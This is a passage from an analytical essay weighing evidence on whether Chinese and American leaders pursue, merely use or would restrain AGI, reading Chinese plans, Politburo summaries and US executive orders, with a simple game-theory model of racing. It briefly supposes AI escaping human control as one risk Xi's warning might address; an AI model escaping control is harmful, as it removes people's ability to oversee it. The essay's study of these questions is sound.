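# Do Chinese and American leaders differ in their attitude to developing AGI? The evidence

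## What it would mean for a government to want AGI, and what counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government can spend heavily on AI for factories, hospitals, policing and weapons while caring little whether anyone ever builds AGI. American officials and AI companies nevertheless often describe China as a rival in a race to AGI, and they give that race as a reason for moving fast. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in a staged debate based on arguments from early 2025, pointed out that this account assumes China is racing towards AGI too, and that few people check that assumption.

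Whether China is racing to build AGI depends on its leaders' intentions, which we can't infer from who is ahead. China could be racing hard despite being behind, or it could be level with the United States and have no interest in AGI. Whether the United States is racing is less obvious than the rhetoric suggests, since its government does not build the models.

### AGI, superintelligence and "super intelligence"

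Definitions of AGI vary widely, and some include a timeline. ChinaTalk counts people as believers in AGI only if they expect it within years rather than decades and think that this justifies large investment now. These beliefs are best kept separate, because an official may think AGI is possible but distant, near and frightening, or near and worth any sacrifice. Whatever its officials believe, a state pursues AGI only when it makes a deliberate effort to reach it, and restrains AGI only when it deliberately acts to slow, limit or forbid it.

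The term AGI is used even more loosely in China. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, written by someone who has attended many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, reports that Chinese academics and executives often mean quite different things by it, sometimes within one company. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, dismisses most company talk of AGI as fundraising. His own candidate for AGI is very different from what OpenAI has in mind. It is Tong Tong, a simulated child who began with toys on a table and now does household chores and runs errands in a virtual town. The official Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI, so "general AI" is the safer translation when the meaning is unclear.

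Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the American government has used almost the same word for AI in general, including software as ordinary as a spam filter. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super", which Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) criticised as likely to cause confusion. A week later Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*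 (2026) gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

The meaning may still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, although only Congress can change the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, but that does not amount to adopting it.

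So an American official's praise for "super intelligence" is not evidence that the official wants superintelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced a body of that name under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The name would have been startling before September, but now it shows only that the body deals with AI. Some members of Congress still use the older sense. In the same week as Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Neither bill has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI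 development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

### Who decides

In China the Communist Party stands above the state. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping, chairs the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-member inner circle of a Politburo of about two dozen. The Central Committee ranks below them, has several hundred members and generally meets twice a year, as Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A* explains. The Party leaves day-to-day administration to the State Council, which is roughly a cabinet and is led by Premier Li Qiang. Officials within this hierarchy can still have different aims. Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) described leaders and institutions competing for influence at every level, but it appeared just before Xi took over, and he has since moved a good deal of power to the top.

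The body to watch for AGI is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023. According to Asia Society's *Technology* (2023), the Commission chooses the state's strategic science missions and major research projects, and coordinates the national laboratories. A Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, would presumably start there. According to IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies security, the Commission marks a return to the centralised, Party-led science of the Cold War. The Commission is also opaque. Beijing did not name its leader or members when it set the Commission up, and the Asia Society's analysts thought Xi might well lead it himself. State media did not reveal until June 2024 that the head was instead Ding Xuexiang, the top-ranking vice-premier (Zheng, *China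 reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*).

Ordinary Chinese AI policy comes from bodies below the Politburo. The most useful account of who makes it is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) by the analyst Matt Sheehan, who warns that parts of it are informed speculation. The State Council issued the two major development plans, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of 2025, which aims to spread the use of AI across industry, society and government. Nearly all the binding rules come from the ministries below it and, above all, from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. After the release of ChatGPT, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across government, but never announced this. A strict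 rule from the internet regulator may therefore be better evidence of that office's worries about online content than of the Politburo's view of AGI.

In the United States, the president directs the agencies through executive orders, while Congress passes the laws and votes the money. Private companies, rather than either branch, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump credited America's lead to its AI industry and to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The order makes it policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026) and, according to The Standard, rules out mandatory licensing before a new model's release. That September, six technology companies signed an accord with voluntary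 commitments on controls and audits. Vance praised this preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

In practice, a handful of companies decide whether the United States pursues AGI, and the government shows its attitude mainly through what it permits and supports. Congress could take over more of that decision. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs are promising to investigate AI companies, but that the form of any legislation is unclear.

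China has ambitious companies too. The head of DeepSeek, one of its leading AI laboratories, has said that AGI is the firm's goal. But a founder's ambition is poor evidence of what the Politburo wants, because the Politburo tells the country its aims through its own channels.

### Which Chinese texts carry weight

Foreign journalists tend to quote whichever Chinese text is easiest to find. In the weeks after Trump's first election, for example, *The Guardian* ran a headline about China planning to take Taiwan by force, based on an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market paper (The China Project, *Who speaks for the Chinese government?*, 2017). Alice Miller, a scholar of Chinese politics, says a text has as much authority as its issuer has in the institutional hierarchy. She gives the *Global Times* no authority because it is a "commercial vehicle" and does not speak for its parent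 paper, the *People's Daily* (quoted in 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports*).

For AI, Miller's rule gives roughly this order, from the top down:

1. The general secretary's report to the Party Congress, every five years. The think tank CSIS, which translates Chinese documents, ranks it as "arguably the most authoritative document" in the system, because the Party uses it to fix its position on all major policy issues.
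2. Decisions of the Central Committee, including the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* for each five-year plan. The state's own plan comes afterwards. The drafters of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* acknowledge that they followed the Recommendations, and they present the result as the "strategic intentions of the state".
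3. Official summaries of Politburo meetings and study sessions. Xi spoke at a session on AI in 2025, the first on that subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre.
4. State Council plans, such as the AI+ initiative.
5. Rules and notices from ministries and the Cyberspace Administration.
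6. State media. The *People's Daily*, the Xinhua news agency and the broadcaster CCTV stand highest, with the *Global Times* well below them, in the ranking given by Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*.

Exact wording matters more in these texts than a Western reader would expect. The leadership coins set phrases, called *tifa*, and officials repeat them verbatim. According to RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, the Party treats each phrase as a precise political assessment, so changing the wording changes the assessment. A new phrase about AI in a Politburo summary is therefore some evidence that the Party's assessment has changed, even when the phrase looks like boilerplate.

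The highest-level documents cover everything from grain to the armed forces, so they give AI only a few lines, which can be interpreted in different ways. Lower-level documents are more detailed but have less authority. A claim about what the leadership wants is strongest when specific orders in lower-level documents are consistent with a vague phrase in a top-level one.

### Why attitudes matter: a worked example

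Suppose two governments each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back, and each values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

| Own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best (worth 4 to each). Racing alone (3) brings an advantage but also the dangers of the technology, racing together is worth 2, and restraining alone is the worst result (0). If a government thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 50%, the government expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, although it would rather that neither did. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing,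 so it holds back.

In a race dynamic, each side speeds up because it believes the other is doing so. Two governments that both prefer restraint can end up racing only because they misjudge each other.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint would then be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so the government races whatever it believes about the other side. (Game theorists call the game with a payoff of 3 a stag hunt and the game with a payoff of 5 a prisoner's dilemma.) The tipping point is 4, where a government values winning alone as highly as mutual restraint.

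A leadership with little interest in AGI may not much mind being the only one to hold back, because it doubts there is much to win. If its payoff for restraining alone is 2.5 instead of 0, and the rest of the original table is unchanged, restraint is better than racing at every value of *p*.

The claim that China is racing is a claim that *p* is low. It justifies American speed only if the speaker would prefer mutual restraint but doubts that it's available. For someone who values winning alone at 5, China's intentions make no difference to the choice. The attitudes of both leaderships therefore matter, and learning that Beijing doesn't want to race would slow Washington down only if Washington already preferred mutual restraint. The model is crude, because real states can hold back by degrees, watch each other and change course, and neither China nor the United States is a single player.

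### Three hypotheses and what they predict

A country's leaders might pursue AGI, want useful AI without aiming at AGI, or be willing to restrain AGI. In the second case, their priority is diffusion, meaning the spread of existing AI through the economy. Each hypothesis makes different predictions about what leaders say, where they put money and computing power, and what rules they make.

| Hypothesis | Words | Money | Rules |
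|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | The most authoritative texts make human-level AI a goal and put someone in charge of reaching it | The state gathers funds and chips into a few very large training projects | The state clears obstacles for frontier training and regulates around it |
| Useful AI | Leaders talk about industry, services and productivity; general AI appears, if at all, in a list of technologies | Funds spread across many sectors, mostly for adoption | Rules address harms from products in use, such as banned content or fraud |
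| Restraint | Leaders give loss of control as a reason to slow down, and say at what point | The state withholds funds or chips from the most dangerous training | Limits apply to capability or to training itself, and the state enforces them against its own companies |

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, supports the view that China is pursuing AGI, tracing AGI objectives in Chinese plans back to 2017. ChinaTalk judged in 2025 that the sceptical case was stronger, at least on government policy. Different hypotheses can be true of different people in one leadership, or of the same people at different times. For example, a government may want useful AI this year and sharply slow its development after an accident.

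An observation helps only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the others, and much of the evidence people cite in this debate fits more than one row. Speeches about the enormous importance of AI fit all three. A $47 billion Chinese semiconductor fund would suit a sprint to AGI, but, as ChinaTalk's sceptic objects, narrower economic or military aims would justify it just as well. A state that restrains AGI might be expected to have a licensing requirement that delays a chatbot for months, but so might a state that censors the internet.

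A government's silence about AGI is hard to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how likely a government pursuing AGI would be to say so. Suppose a government that pursues AGI would announce the goal 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would announce it 5% of the time. Silence then has a probability of 40% in the first case and 95% in the second, so it should cut the odds of pursuit by more than half. But if a pursuing government would keep quiet 90% of the time, the probabilities are 90% and 95%, and silence is almost no evidence either way. China took fifteen months to reveal who ran its top science commission, so the second set of numbers can't be dismissed. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese officials say little about AGI, and outsiders fill the gap with guesses, including a hidden Manhattan Project. Spending is better evidence than silence, because very large data centres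 and their power supplies are hard to hide.

### Insincere words and missing chips

Public statements may be insincere. Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. In a ChinaTalk debate, the sceptic argues that a state in a race would not talk this way, while the believer dismisses the statement as diplomacy meant to keep Americans calm. Both readings are possible. American speakers have motives too, since an executive who wants lighter regulation or a government contract benefits when China seems threatening.

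The best protection against being misled is to give more weight to statements that would cause problems for the government if they were false. A false claim in a speech to foreigners causes few. A five-year plan contains instructions to the state's own officials, so a leadership that used one to mislead Washington would also mislead its own ministries and provinces. It could still send them secret orders alongside the plan, but that would be harder, though not impossible, to keep up over many years and across many agencies. That possibility is one more reason to check statements against budgets and enforcement.

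The other difficulty is that a shortage of chips can look like a lack of interest in AGI. American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips, so if China builds no giant training cluster, its leaders may not want one, or they may want one badly and lack the chips to fill it. Total spending on computing power cannot settle which is true. How a state distributes its chips is better evidence, because a leadership intent on AGI would concentrate scarce chips. ChinaTalk's sceptic answers the shortage argument by pointing out that China's existing chips are scattered across small and often underused clusters. This is not conclusive either, because local governments and companies bought many of those chips for their own reasons, and the central government may lack the means to collect them.

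In the United States, by contrast, companies spend so much on frontier models that the government could pursue AGI without a large programme of its own, simply by not interfering. A lack of federal funding for AGI would therefore not be evidence that the government is indifferent to it, and a vast private data centre would not prove that AGI is a national goal.

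## Chinese plans and Party documents

China's leaders have issued plans and speeches about AI for almost a decade, but have said very little in them about general AI. A 2017 State Council plan, the summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 each mention it in a phrase or a sentence. Analysts who read these passages disagree about whether China has a national project to build AGI. They disagree partly about translation and partly about how much the passages oblige anyone to do.

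### From a research topic to the Politburo

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its research topics include "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". According to *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), the plan mentions general AI only this once, in passing. Matthew Johnson gives the phrase much more weight in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, arguing that the State Council was defining new-generation AI to include general AI, which would make AGI part of the official concept from the start. He also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". That is weak evidence, because generalisation, the ability to handle cases unlike the training data, is just as desirable in a face-recognition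 system.

The Chinese state's spending did not look like an attempt to build AGI. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* says the "AI megaproject" of those years amounted to about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

In October 2018 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers". Johnson treats the speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, but accepts that Xi never used the term. Xi's words would fit any ambitious research programme as well as they would fit one aimed at AGI.

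In late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI (重视通用人工智能发展), build an innovation ecosystem around it and guard against risks, according to the official summary of its meeting. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide wrote that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI, and saw a clear shift towards the kind of technology that DeepMind and OpenAI were building.

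It is unclear what the Politburo meant by the term. The Chinese phrase is literally "general artificial intelligence", and its first word, *tongyong* (通用), is the everyday opposite of *zhuanyong* (专用), "special-purpose". *Tongyong* can also describe a factory's machine tools, so the word does not by itself imply human-level intelligence. But Chinese researchers also use the whole phrase for what English speakers call AGI.

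The *People's Daily* published an explanation a couple of months later, as Party newspapers often do after a big announcement. Its author divided AI into a specialised kind, which does particular tasks with particular algorithms, and a general kind. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both take this contrast to show that the Politburo meant versatile software. The article's example supports this reading. It describes a system that combines text, images and speech and draws on related experience when given a new task, and companies were already working on such systems in 2023. The author also placed general AI in its "early stages", which fits ChatGPT better than a technology that doesn't exist yet.

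However, the same passage says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can reason from one case to another as people do. Strong AI usually means something well beyond a chatbot. Gao Wen, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in 2018, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the field was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", as ChinaTalk reports, so he did not think strong AI had arrived two years after ChatGPT. Heide records another definition, from the state-run *Economic Daily*, of a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity are more than a general-purpose tool would need, but this definition doesn't require the system to match people at anything.

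The Politburo probably meant something broader than chatbots but much vaguer than AGI. ChatGPT had just shown that one model could do many jobs, and the leadership wanted China to have the same kind of technology. The phrase is evidence that the leaders had a new interest in it, but not of how far that interest went.

### What ministries and cities made of it

Lower officials had to turn the Politburo's sentence into programmes, which showed how they understood it. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, by 2025. American companies were by then building clusters of 100,000, about a hundred times as many, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic. If the ministry had believed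 the Politburo had ordered it to reach AGI, it would surely have asked for more, even with chips in short supply.

Beijing's city government took the matter more seriously. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, it published a set of measures on general AI and a plan for an industry partnership. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent". They planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, and to give developers of large models priority in using it. They also formed a data partnership with nine initial members. On safety, they wanted regulators to assess models with "social mobilisation capabilities", or the ability to sway public opinion on a large scale, and they encouraged research on aligning AI with human intentions. Heide was struck by the inclusion of alignment because it was central to safety research at Western laboratories.

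The Beijing measures also called for research on new paths to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. This sounds like research on AGI, but most of the rest of the text does not. Chan finds that it uses "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably and offers the usual support for chips, data, models and applications in areas such as medicine, finance, city government and self-driving cars.

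Other local governments followed, and Johnson presents them as testbeds for a national AGI effort. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" with more than 120 enterprises. Anhui province helped run a similar national contest with more than 300 project teams, and offered subsidies worth millions to winners who set up locally. But in 2023 the organisers of both contests asked people to apply general AI, so they must have believed it already existed. They can't have meant AGI, and were presumably thinking of large models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

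Elsewhere, the stronger meaning fits better. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city founded in 2020 with support from the science and education ministries, aims to build agents with humans' core cognitive abilities. In April 2025, Shanghai's economic officials divided general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which looks more like a research agenda than a list of products for hospitals to buy. So Chinese officials use one phrase for both meanings, and only the context shows which they intend.

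Early excitement about AGI also seems to have faded among politicians. Some delegates to the legislature's 2023 annual session called for an AGI "moonshot", but by 2024 most of them regarded AGI as a distant goal with little relevance to China's economy, according to a ChinaTalk account quoted in Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025).

### Xi's goals and Xi's warning

The next high-level text was the July 2024 decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a full meeting devoted to economic reform. It called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. Such decisions carry authority, but the line on AI safety was short, and by spring 2025 ChinaTalk could find no substantive result apart from a new safety association that seemed to exist mainly to talk to foreigners.

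Xi returned to AI at the Politburo study session of 25 April 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's success had apparently surprised the leadership and made it more confident. A study session is a two-hour meeting built around an expert's lecture, which Party staff help prepare. One professor spent more than three months on his lecture, and a speaker may go through three dress rehearsals. According to ChinaTalk, the general secretary uses these sessions more to settle and publicize his view than to launch new policy, although ministries sometimes quote his remarks in later rules. The published summary of Xi's closing comments is therefore good evidence of what he wanted officials to hear.

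Xi told them to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, in Johnson's translation, and to build Chinese hardware and software that nobody abroad could cut off. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change. His main instruction, given in the title and first paragraph of the summary, was to rely on China's own strength and orient AI towards applications. The most similar instructions in 2018 had been less prominent. He did not mention AGI. The measures he listed included tax incentives, government procurement and AI lessons at every level of schooling, all of which would help to spread the technology.

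ChinaTalk concluded that Xi had "definitively" given no special emphasis to AGI, but noted that he also wanted to plan computing power nationally and share data. A state would need to do both whether it was pursuing AGI or trying to put cheap AI in every county hospital.

Xi's warning about the risks of AI was newer than his goals. He called the risks "unprecedented" and asked for systems of "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". This went further than his remarks in 2018, and possibly further than anything he had said before. ChinaTalk thought the warning echoed Chinese safety experts who worry about catastrophe. That may be right, but Xi did not say what kind of emergency he meant. The same systems could be used to respond to an AI that escapes control or to a wave of forged videos that causes panic. He also did not name any point at which development should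 slow down.

Eleven months after the meeting, the 15th Five-Year Plan called for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, and for controls covering safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This made Xi's phrase an instruction to the state, so it is harder to dismiss as rhetoric, though carrying it out still requires agencies, powers and staff.

### The AI+ plan

The State Council's AI+ plan, published in August 2025, calls for new devices, agents and applications that use AI to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with AI in use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, calls these figures aspirations and reports that observers commonly see them as Beijing's way of signalling to officials and companies where it wants their effort to go. They don't look like engineering targets, since it isn't obvious what would count as 90% penetration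 by agents or who would check.

In July 2026 Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan to 2030, repeated the national goal of more than 90% adoption and added a local target of a core AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan. Chongqing officials who want to please Beijing therefore have an adoption target to meet, and that target doesn't depend on AI models improving further.

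Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the AI+ plan and compares it to the Internet+ initiative of 2015, which spread an existing technology through industry and public services. The comparison fits the plan's method but may understate its ambition. The State Council expects AI to bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and deep changes in "relations of production". In Marxist theory, the relations of production are the arrangements by which people own things and work for one another, and changes in them separate one historical era from the next. This wording suggests that the government expects AI to change society more than an ordinary new technology would. Arcesati likewise thinks the leadership sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

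Johnson goes further and treats the plan's targets as "AGI-linked". He points to its calls for foundation models for science, companies that build their whole operation around AI, and a society in which people and machines live in "symbiosis". AGI would make all of these easier, but none requires it, and leaders could expect a revolution just from putting good AI into every factory, office and school.

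### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan, read in two ways

Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, against six in the 2021 plan. General AI gets less than half a sentence, in the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The sentence is an instruction to encourage innovation in multimodal models (which handle text, images and sound together), agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and group intelligence (many systems working together), and its final clause is "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

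In the strong sense, the state is to explore paths to AGI, and in the weak sense, ways of developing AI that can do many different jobs. Two experts in the same DigiChina collection translate the phrase differently, Paul Triolo as "artificial general intelligence" and Johanna Costigan as "general-purpose AI".

The next sentence is evidence for the weak sense. It is a call for "general large models" (通用大模型) and industry-specific models (行业专用模型) to develop side by side. Here *tongyong* is contrasted with *zhuanyong* ("special-purpose") and can only mean general-purpose. The drafters are careful with set phrases, so they are unlikely to have used the word in a quite different sense one line earlier.

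But that sentence is also hard to reconcile with the weak sense. General-purpose models already exist, and the document calls for more of them to be built and used. If general AI meant only this, it is hard to see what would be left to explore. The word "path" also suggests a goal that hasn't been reached yet.

The clause also resembles earlier local wording. In 2023, city officials in Beijing asked for new paths to general AI through embodied and brain-inspired systems. In 2025, Shanghai's officials listed embodied and group intelligence among the branches of general AI, and the national plan puts general AI directly after those two fields. On balance, the surrounding words slightly favour reading the clause as a research goal beyond today's models, perhaps by routes other than ever-larger language models. They don't establish that the goal is human-level AI, because nothing in the passage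 compares machines with people.

The verb matters more than the noun. Chinese planners use different verbs for different degrees of commitment, and "explore" is one of the weaker ones:

| Task in the 15th Five-Year Plan | What the state is to do |
|---|---|
| AI+ initiative | Implement in full (全面实施) |
| Basic AI theory and core technology | Speed up breakthroughs (加快突破) |
| Multimodal models, agents, embodied and group intelligence | Encourage innovation (鼓励) |
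| Ultra-large computing clusters | Study the case for building them (论证建设) |
| General AI | Explore paths (探索) |
| Spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren | Explore introducing them (探索推行) |

"Explore" does express some intent, since the drafters also use it for rules on who owns AI-generated content, which China will need sooner or later. But it calls only for studies and trials. Even if the noun does mean AGI, the leadership is asking for about as much commitment to it as to school holidays, and the clause sets no deadline or measure of success. The government's 2026 work report, which covers what officials should do that year, doesn't mention the subject. Costigan infers that Beijing regards general AI as worth pursuing in the longer term but not as urgent.

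A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* suggested that the plan's drafters gave AGI so little space because they didn't understand what it would mean. The drafters may equally have understood the idea and thought AGI was decades away.

### The case that AGI is the aim

Johnson argues that Chinese policy pursues both breakthroughs at the frontier and diffusion through the economy, and that the leadership expects each to support the other. Adoption brings in money and political support, while breakthroughs lead towards a general intelligence under Chinese control. In his view, then, a plan that concentrates on factories and hospitals doesn't show that the leadership is indifferent to AGI. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results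 into products on a large scale. Johnson also thinks that DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded the leadership that AGI was attainable, and that Xi's speech in April 2025 therefore tacitly endorsed the goal.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable. Authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. The history of the phrase supports this reading. The researcher Pei Wang proposed it as a name for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI". If Hannas and Chang are right, the dispute over translation is a distraction, because the State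 Council was already referring to AGI in 2017.

Americans tend to overlook possible routes to AGI other than large language models. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) discussed five theoretical paths to general AI, four months before ChatGPT made large language models look like the obvious one. Later CSET work on Wuhan describes how exposing AI to real-world problems there supports progress towards general AI. If AGI comes from machines that learn by acting in the world, then a programme for robots and city management may be AGI research too, and China could be pursuing AGI without a giant cluster for training language models.

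This is the best argument for the pursuit hypothesis, and it weakens the inference that leaders who talk about applications don't want AGI. The linguistic argument is less decisive than it looks, because most documents about AI come from researchers, who may use the two terms interchangeably when the Politburo does not. The organisers in Inner Mongolia and Anhui plainly used the Chinese term for existing software.

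Johnson's textual evidence is also weakest at the point most important to his argument. He says AGI entered national industrial strategy at a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025, but the phrase he quotes from it is "general large models", once again paired with industry-specific ones. Those are the versatile models that companies already sell. If every step towards adoption is also a step towards AGI, it is hard to imagine an adoption plan that would count against his theory. He did make a forecast that can be checked, that Beijing would set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The main text of the Five-Year Plan's AI chapters, published five months later, contains a call for a system to evaluate what models can do, but no level for them to reach.

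### The case that the plans are about diffusion

American policymakers discuss AGI as a prize that one country will win, perhaps soon, by building AI that improves itself. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, finds none of this in Chinese policy. The documents have timetables for adopting AI but none for a sudden jump in capability. He thinks Chinese officials regard AI as something like electricity or the internet, which nobody "won".

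He also disputes the suspicion that Beijing is hiding its real aim. Official bodies use the term for general AI in public, several cities have institutes named after it, and the founders of DeepSeek and other companies talk freely about reaching AGI. He argues that a government that wanted to conceal an AGI programme would have told them to stop. This is a reasonable point about secrecy in general, but it does not rule out a separate programme that nobody discusses.

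Because words can mislead, Chan proposes three signs of a sprint: a rush to import as many American chips as possible, a state takeover of scattered data centres, and a move from open models, which anyone can download, to closed ones. In February 2026 he saw none of them. The signs are useful but imperfect, because a government expecting a long contest for AGI might also accept fewer foreign chips while it built its own industry. Policy on open models may also be changing. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), public reports by July 2026 indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models.

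Rinehart similarly describes China as racing to embed AI throughout the economy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) adds that most of the influential advisers in China don't expect AGI soon and doubt that current methods will be enough to reach it. It also says it is unclear whether the top leaders want AGI at all, since they haven't made it a national priority or target.

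In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Two months earlier, he had written only that Beijing *seemed* not to care about the race to AGI. The plans and Party documents support the earlier, more careful wording. They show that AGI is not a stated priority, but they can't show that no top leader wants it.

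Even so, the diffusion reading explains the documents better. None of them makes human-level AI a goal or puts anyone in charge of reaching it, and the Five-Year Plan puts general AI at the end of a list of technologies. Johnson and Chan also disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both accept that China wants better models as well as wider use. They differ over whether the better models are meant to lead to AGI, and a single official sentence giving a date and a level of capability would do much to settle that.

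### What planning documents can reveal

A Chinese plan is a good guide to what Beijing will reward. Officials read it to find out what will bring them funding and promotion, so thousands of them will respond differently to a 90% adoption target than to an invitation to "explore". It is a poorer guide to what will happen. The AI megaproject became a collection of small grants, and the 2024 safety system had produced little after most of a year.

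Plans are also a poor guide to what companies will do on their own. DeepSeek developed inside an investment firm, High-Flyer, with no outside investors, and its success seems to have surprised the leadership as much as anyone. Ben Murphy points out in the DigiChina collection that the 15th Five-Year Plan gives leading enterprises more freedom to choose technical routes and allocate spending on state-funded projects. A company set on AGI could therefore pursue it partly with public money, even if the Politburo had never decided that China should build it.

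The documents also lag behind developments in AI. The Politburo held its first study session on AI about two and a half years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its second about two and a half years after ChatGPT was released. The Politburo can react faster, as it did in April 2023, but the Five-Year Plan runs until 2030 and records what the leadership was willing to put in writing by early 2026. If Xi has changed his mind about AGI since then, the first sign is more likely to be a new phrase in a Politburo summary, or an unusually large order for chips, than a revised plan.

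## American policy documents and the politics of the race

Readers have to infer American intentions from executive orders, strategies, commission reports and the president's remarks, because the United States has no five-year plan and no ruling party that fixes the meaning of official phrases. These sources vary in authority as much as Chinese texts do. An executive order binds federal agencies until a president cancels it, as Trump cancelled Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. A strategy mixes instructions with hopes. A commission that advises Congress can recommend anything, because nobody has to act on its recommendations, and the most explicit American call for AGI comes from such a commission.

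### Leadership in AI, with one exception

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. It committed the United States to leading the world in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but did not make AGI a goal. It also told the military and intelligence agencies to make more use of the most capable models. The memorandum acknowledged that recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government, and warned that competitors might soon spend on a scale that American developers couldn't match without government help.

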